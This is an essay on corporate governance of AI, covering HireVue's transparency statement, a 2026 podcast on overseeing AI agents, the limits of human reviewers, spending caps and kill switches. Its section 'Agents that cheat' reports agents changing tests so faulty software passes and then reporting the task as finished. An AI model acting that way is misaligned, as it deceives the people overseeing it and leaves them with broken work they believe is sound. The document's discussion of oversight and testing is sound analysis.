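The hardest problem is technical, because an account of how a company built and tested a model does not show why the model gave a particular answer. HireVue's language model turns each interview answer into 768 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning, and a second model converts them into a score. To find out which words affect the score, HireVue removes sentences from sample answers and checks how the scores change. It found that phrases such as "deal with challenges" raise the score for adaptability. This method is useful, but it does not show whether those phrases are good evidence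 that someone is adaptable.

HireVue's scores have an average correlation of 0.69 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores therefore account for roughly half of the variation in the ratings (0.69 squared is about 0.48). That correlation is respectable for a test of this kind, and HireVue says it equals or beats published research. The software and an expert can still disagree substantially about one applicant, and the applicant cannot learn from a general statement whether they did.

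Larger models are even harder to interpret. The Court of Justice's suggestion partly avoids this difficulty, because a company can change one fact about a customer, run the model again and report the result without understanding how the model calculated it.

### Uptake and effect

In March 2022 Greenman said that a growing number of organisations were starting to prepare statements, but few seem to have finished them. Best Practice AI's *Our AI Ethics*, which lists the firm's achievements, names only Healthily and HireVue. Other organisations have produced similar documents with no apparent connection to the firm. For example, the *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* from Healthdirect, an Australian health service, describes how the service uses AI and checks that the AI is safe.

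Nobody appears to have published a study of whether these statements increase trust, reduce complaints or help companies in court. HireVue said in 2024 that publishing its statement had been "pivotal in building trust", but gave no figures. Its customers may not have followed its example. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its discussions with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, many did not give candidates transparent information, and employers did not consistently let candidates challenge decisions. The findings were not specific to HireVue, but an applicant who reads its statement and still wants to know why she was rejected has to ask the employer.

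## Overseeing generative AI and AI agents as a core business skill

Gordon and Greenman's 2021 briefing prepared directors for software that makes predictions, which they called narrow and brittle. HireVue's software, for example, scores an interview, and the employer decides what to do with the score. Much of the AI that companies have bought since 2022 can also write the rejection letter, and some of it can send the letter. "Narrow" no longer describes the leading products, since one model can draft a contract, write software and answer customers. "Brittle" is still more accurate, although the failures are now harder to spot than a school bus labelled as a snow plough.

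Two details in the briefing matter more now than they did then because they are central to overseeing AI agents, which carry out actions, such as spending money or changing records, as well as giving answers. In its checklist for AI projects, Best Practice AI told companies to decide how a prediction would lead to action and how far to automate that step. A slide on Deutsche Telekom included the advice that AI systems should have a "kill switch".

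### Gordon on generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content on request. Gordon has written about it mainly as a threat to public information. Best Practice AI describes his 2022 article "Fact from fiction in the age of Generative AI" as covering the challenges of such content and the role of fact-checkers. In *ChatGPT's threat to Google is that it makes search worse, not better* (2022), published less than three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, he worried that computers would spread false material faster than human editors and fact-checkers could check it.

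In that essay, Gordon describes how his firm gave an AI tool the text of some telephone conversations. The tool's output stated that the caller had announced the call was being recorded for training. Two minutes later, given the same text, the tool produced an answer that stated with certainty that the call was not being recorded. Any company with a call centre needs its compliance department to get this sort of fact right, and either answer would have looked fine alone. Gordon also argued that once content takes seconds to make, readers' attention becomes the scarce resource. The same is true of the attention of managers who have to check a company's AI output.

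Best Practice AI wrote about the subject again in a February 2023 Washington Post article on how organisations can protect themselves from AI that confidently produces false information. The firm calls it "our op-ed", so Gordon shares the credit.

Newer models still make such mistakes. Full Fact, the charity where Gordon is a trustee, found chatbots giving false information about wars and AI-generated images. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had not tested the version of ChatGPT that consumers normally use. For two of the stories, a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned political video, the models that had been wrong gave correct answers after Full Fact published its fact checks. A company cannot expect the same help with its own affairs, because nobody will publish fact checks of events such as its phone calls.

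### The June 2026 podcast episode

Gordon and Theodoros Evgeniou, a professor of technology at the business school INSEAD, host *The Age of Intelligence*, a podcast recorded at the school. On 6 June 2026 they released a 38-minute interview with Ray Eitel-Porter, who led the responsible AI practice at the consultancy Accenture and co-wrote the book *Governing the Machine*.

The show's written summary gives most of the arguments without naming a speaker. It attributes three to Eitel-Porter: he does not dismiss the risk that an agent could badly damage a mid-sized business, he recommends "cognitive speed bumps" that make people question a machine's output before approving it, and he is cautiously optimistic that companies can govern AI. The idea that governance may become "the cornerstone of management" comes from the show's introduction, so it is safer to attribute it to Gordon and Evgeniou.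 Eitel-Porter made several of the remaining points in an earlier interview, Arkaro Insights' *How to Use AI Without It Going Wrong*.

The episode starts from the difference between chatbots, which answer questions, and agents, which take actions. A chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent can pay a supplier, delete records or contact a customer, so its mistakes take effect at once and may multiply before anyone notices. In the earlier interview, Eitel-Porter compared asking a chatbot for a dinner recipe with giving an agent a credit card and letting it order the ingredients.

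According to the summary, an AI accident could plausibly destroy a company. It gives no example, but ordinary software nearly destroyed one in August 2012, when a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Knight needed an emergency rescue and agreed to a takeover within months. Few companies can lose money as fast as a trading firm, but others come closer to that risk when they give an AI agent access to payments or customer records.

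Errors also build up when several agents share a job. Eitel-Porter's example is a request for a week's holiday. One agent reads the company's policy, another checks how much leave the employee has taken, a third checks which colleagues will be away, and a fourth makes the booking. If each agent is right 99% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and no agent corrects another's mistakes, the whole chain is right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

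### Using the controls a company already has

The episode's advice is to review existing procurement, compliance, risk, legal and operational controls with AI in mind rather than build a separate bureaucracy. Procurement staff could require suppliers to give notice before changing the model behind an agent. Finance could give the agent a spending limit, as it would a new employee, and IT could give it its own login so that the records show which actions were the agent's.

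Eitel-Porter suggests letting an agent spend up to £10 without asking, and restricting it to tools and data sources that the company has checked. An agent could still make 1,000 purchases of £9.99, spending £9,990 without breaking the £10 limit, so the company should also cap its total daily spending.

The regulation predicted in the episode would set separate rules for sectors such as healthcare, finance and recruitment. Existing controls suit this approach because, for example, a bank's compliance staff already know the banking rules. Multinationals may still want one internal standard. Eitel-Porter says Shell starts from the EU's AI Act everywhere and considers requests for local exceptions.

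### The business owner

According to the podcast, the business owner of an AI system should be accountable for it and own "both the upside and the risk". The IT department, the lawyers and the supplier all have work to do, but none of them can take the owner's place.

In a hypothetical company, a sales director introduces an agent to handle refunds. It saves £400,000 a year in staff costs but also pays out £500,000 in refunds that customers were not owed. If the finance department's budget absorbs the mistaken refunds, the sales director reports a success while the company loses £100,000. If the sales budget takes both the savings and the mistaken refunds, the director has a reason to fix the agent or switch it off.

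The rule works less well when the harm is outside the company or appears late. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the owner faces no consequences unless the applicant complains, and the owner may have changed jobs by the time the applicant wins a claim. The company therefore still needs the independent check on the risk register, and it could delay part of the owner's bonus until the system has run for a year or two.

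Business executives may not want the work either. Eitel-Porter would prefer one of them to lead a company's whole governance programme, but he finds them hard to recruit. Technology chiefs usually led such programmes at first, and lawyers and privacy officers later became involved. He now cares less about the leader's department than about whether the person has commitment, a budget and enough influence to make other departments cooperate. A company can accept a lawyer as head of the programme and still require every system to have a business owner.

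### Three questions for the board

The episode gives boards three questions to ask:

1. Who is accountable?
2. Do we know where AI is being used?
3. Have people been trained well enough to use it safely and productively?

A part-time board can get through these three questions in one meeting, an advantage over the Institute of Directors' list of more than eighty. But management can answer each with a reassuring sentence. Directors will learn more if they ask for a named owner for each system, the inventory itself, and evidence of what staff can do after their training. For AI agents, they also need to ask what each one can do without permission and who can stop it.

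Eitel-Porter gives the most attention to training. He heard the chief information officer of Paramount, the American media company, say that it had given staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant along with policies and training, but that use was disappointing. Staff became comfortable with Copilot only after the company sat down with individual teams and worked out how it could help with their jobs.

His best example is the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, a British public body with about 300 staff, which he advises as a member of its AI ethics committee. The Ombudsman's first principle is that humans make all decisions. It wants to use AI to sort the jumbled documents that arrive with each complaint, so that investigators can spend their time reading them. All staff had to attend a four-hour workshop in person. The share who expressed confidence and trust in AI rose from 20% to 30%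 before the workshop to more than 90% afterwards.

That is a striking change, but in trust rather than skill, and Eitel-Porter himself worries that people trust AI too much. A better test would give staff AI output containing known mistakes before and after the workshop and count how many they found.

### How much a human reviewer catches

Human oversight means that a person reviews an AI system's output or actions and can stop or change them. According to the episode, this oversight protects a company only if reviewers understand the system, stay alert and have the authority to intervene. London Business School's *Who is in charge*, another podcast discussion of AI agents, adds that reviewers need time.

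Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 99% of them right, leaving 100 errors. A reviewer who checks every decision and catches 70% of the errors leaves 30. At two minutes a decision, this takes about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks for a full-time employee. The reviewer will also make mistakes. If she wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 99 errors, and the company ends up with 129 instead of the original 100.

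A catch rate of 70% may be generous. Eitel-Porter cites a study in which radiologists saw AI readings that included deliberate mistakes. He says their accuracy fell over time from 80% to about 20% for the less experienced and about 45% for the experienced. His figures closely match those from an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023, but that experiment did not measure a decline over time. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 45% correctly.

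The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice on work they know well, although it was small and reviewing a loan is different from reading a mammogram. The table applies the experiment's results to the invented example and adds a more accurate system that nobody checks properly.

| Accuracy of the AI | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Share the reviewer catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
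| 99% | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| 99% | 100 | 45% | 55 |
| 99% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The last row complicates the episode's warning that complacency becomes more dangerous as AI improves. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, the company has fewer errors even when the reviewer catches none of them than it would with an alert reviewer and a system that is right 99% of the time. The danger is that managers will trust the better system with larger decisions because a person is supposedly checking, and ten errors of £50,000 each will cost far more than thirty of £500.

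Companies can measure how alert their reviewers are. Eitel-Porter suggests a test modeled on the fake phishing emails that security teams send to staff. A manager could plant 50 known errors among the decisions awaiting review, and remove any the reviewer missed before they reached a customer. A reviewer who found 35 would score 70%, though with so few errors the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

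A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers work independently. At Full Fact, at least two senior colleagues besides the writer review every fact check. In the invented example, a second reviewer who caught 70% of the remaining 30 errors would leave nine. That reviewer would probably catch fewer after learning a colleague had already approved everything.

Eitel-Porter sees no way to control agents over the next few years without requiring a person to approve their actions at many points. He also warns about over-trust, which is a reason to choose those points carefully. Someone who approves 200 small purchases a day will soon stop reading them, so a company should reserve human review for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse and use automatic limits for the rest.

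### Agents that cheat

Reviewers have to look for cheating as well as honest mistakes. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by changing a test so that faulty software passes it, and then report that they have finished the task. The security company Gray Swan tested for this across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates come from safety tests and do not predict how often an agent will cheat when it processes invoices.

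A new model may also behave differently from the one it replaces. When a supplier says it is changing the model behind an agent, the business owner should have the agent retested.

### The case for governance as a core competence

Gordon does not appear to have explained in one place why governing AI well should be a central business skill, but readers can piece the argument together from the 2021 briefing and the 2026 episode.

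Gordon and Greenman called trust "the key currency for value creation in the European AI world" and named five groups whose trust a company needs. Customers who distrust a company will not share their data, which puts the company at a cost disadvantage. Suppliers and distributors also have to share data. Staff who trust management will let AI tools change how they work. Regulators will get involved earlier as AI spreads, and society will judge a company by its conduct.

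The point about staff is the most convincing, because employees who fear for their jobs can quietly avoid a tool or use it badly. The point about customers is weaker, because people often give data to companies they distrust when the service is convenient. A company that rents a general-purpose model also needs less customer data to get started than one that had to train its own in 2021.

The briefing also claims that the real advantage lies in being able to do AI. In 2021 this mainly meant having data in order, though the briefing listed managing the risks among six things a company must get right. The case for governance is stronger when companies rent their models. Competitors who can all buy the same model differ in how well they use it, and a company that knows which tasks it can safely hand over will use it for more of them. Gordon similarly wrote in 2022 that access to generative AI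 gave nobody an advantage over Google.

The last premise, from the episode, is that customers will pay for assurance that somebody has checked the output and stands behind it. They already do this when they hire an accountant or a surveyor, partly because they can sue if the work is bad. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts, its signature may be worth more than its drafting. But Air Canada's passengers did not expect to pay extra for correct answers about fares. In many businesses, customers regard accuracy as part of what they have already bought, so governance prevents losses but does not let the business charge more.

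The management scholars C. K. Prahalad and Gary Hamel, who popularised the term "core competence" in 1990, said that one should open up a wide variety of markets, contribute significantly to the benefits customers see, and be difficult for competitors to imitate. AI governance could pass the first test, since the same skills apply to lending, hiring and customer service. It passes the second mainly where customers pay for assurance. Whether it passes the third is doubtful, because anyone can download a governance framework or hire a firm like Gordon's, although a rival would take longer to develop staff who know when to distrust a machine. For most companies, AI governance is probably more like good accounting, which is necessary but rarely wins customers.

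The chief executives of two other consultancies also make the larger claim. They argued in Fortune that the winners in AI will be the companies that "govern it best", according to Teneo, the firm one of them runs. Like Gordon, they sell advice, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### Speed, cost and returns

Governance takes time, so a competitor with fewer checks may release a product first. Eitel-Porter replies that companies hold back from AI because they fear it will go wrong, and that governance gives them the confidence to use it more widely. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but less so for a small firm whose staff already use chatbots freely, where any new check will slow somebody down. Eitel-Porter would scale the effort to the company, with a software platform for one that has hundreds of AI systems and a spreadsheet for one that has a few.

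KPMG and INSEAD's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), to which Evgeniou contributed, acknowledges both dangers. In its foreword, three KPMG partners write that a company that is too cautious will lose ground to competitors, and one that is too permissive will lose the trust it needs for people to adopt AI at all. The summary of a March 2026 episode of Gordon and Evgeniou's podcast notes that many AI pilots fail to deliver meaningful returns. A company that delays a project may therefore lose less than it appears to, since the project might have failed.

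The evidence that governance itself pays is weak. Protiviti links board discussion to high returns but does not show which caused the other, and Eitel-Porter offers case studies without comparing those companies with similar ones that did less. The benefit is often an avoided accident, which companies cannot record in their accounts.

A company can at least work out how much governance would have to reduce its risk to be worth the money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that governance costs £300,000 a year and the accident the company fears would cost £20 million. If governance cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 3% to 1%, it saves £400,000 a year on average, which more than covers its cost. A cut from 2% to 1% would save only £200,000. A company that could not survive a £20 million loss might still sensibly pay for governance, as people pay for fire insurance. This is the best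 financial argument for governance at the mid-sized firms Eitel-Porter worries about.

Existing structures may also be too slow. The partners warn in the same KPMG and INSEAD foreword that boards cannot manage AI through "familiar committee structures and quarterly updates". Another of Gordon's guests, the business writer Sangeet Choudary, argued in February 2026 that automating existing workflows locks in constraints that no longer apply. Both views are in tension with the episode's advice to use the systems a company already has.

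The advice works better for existing departments than for existing meeting schedules. Lawyers and procurement staff can keep their jobs and learn to ask new questions, but an agent that takes one action a minute around the clock will take about 130,000 between quarterly board meetings. Only limits built into the system can work at that speed. The board's job is to approve those limits in advance, require management to report serious failures within hours, and have someone demonstrate that the kill switch works and what happens to any payments and messages the agent leaves half finished.
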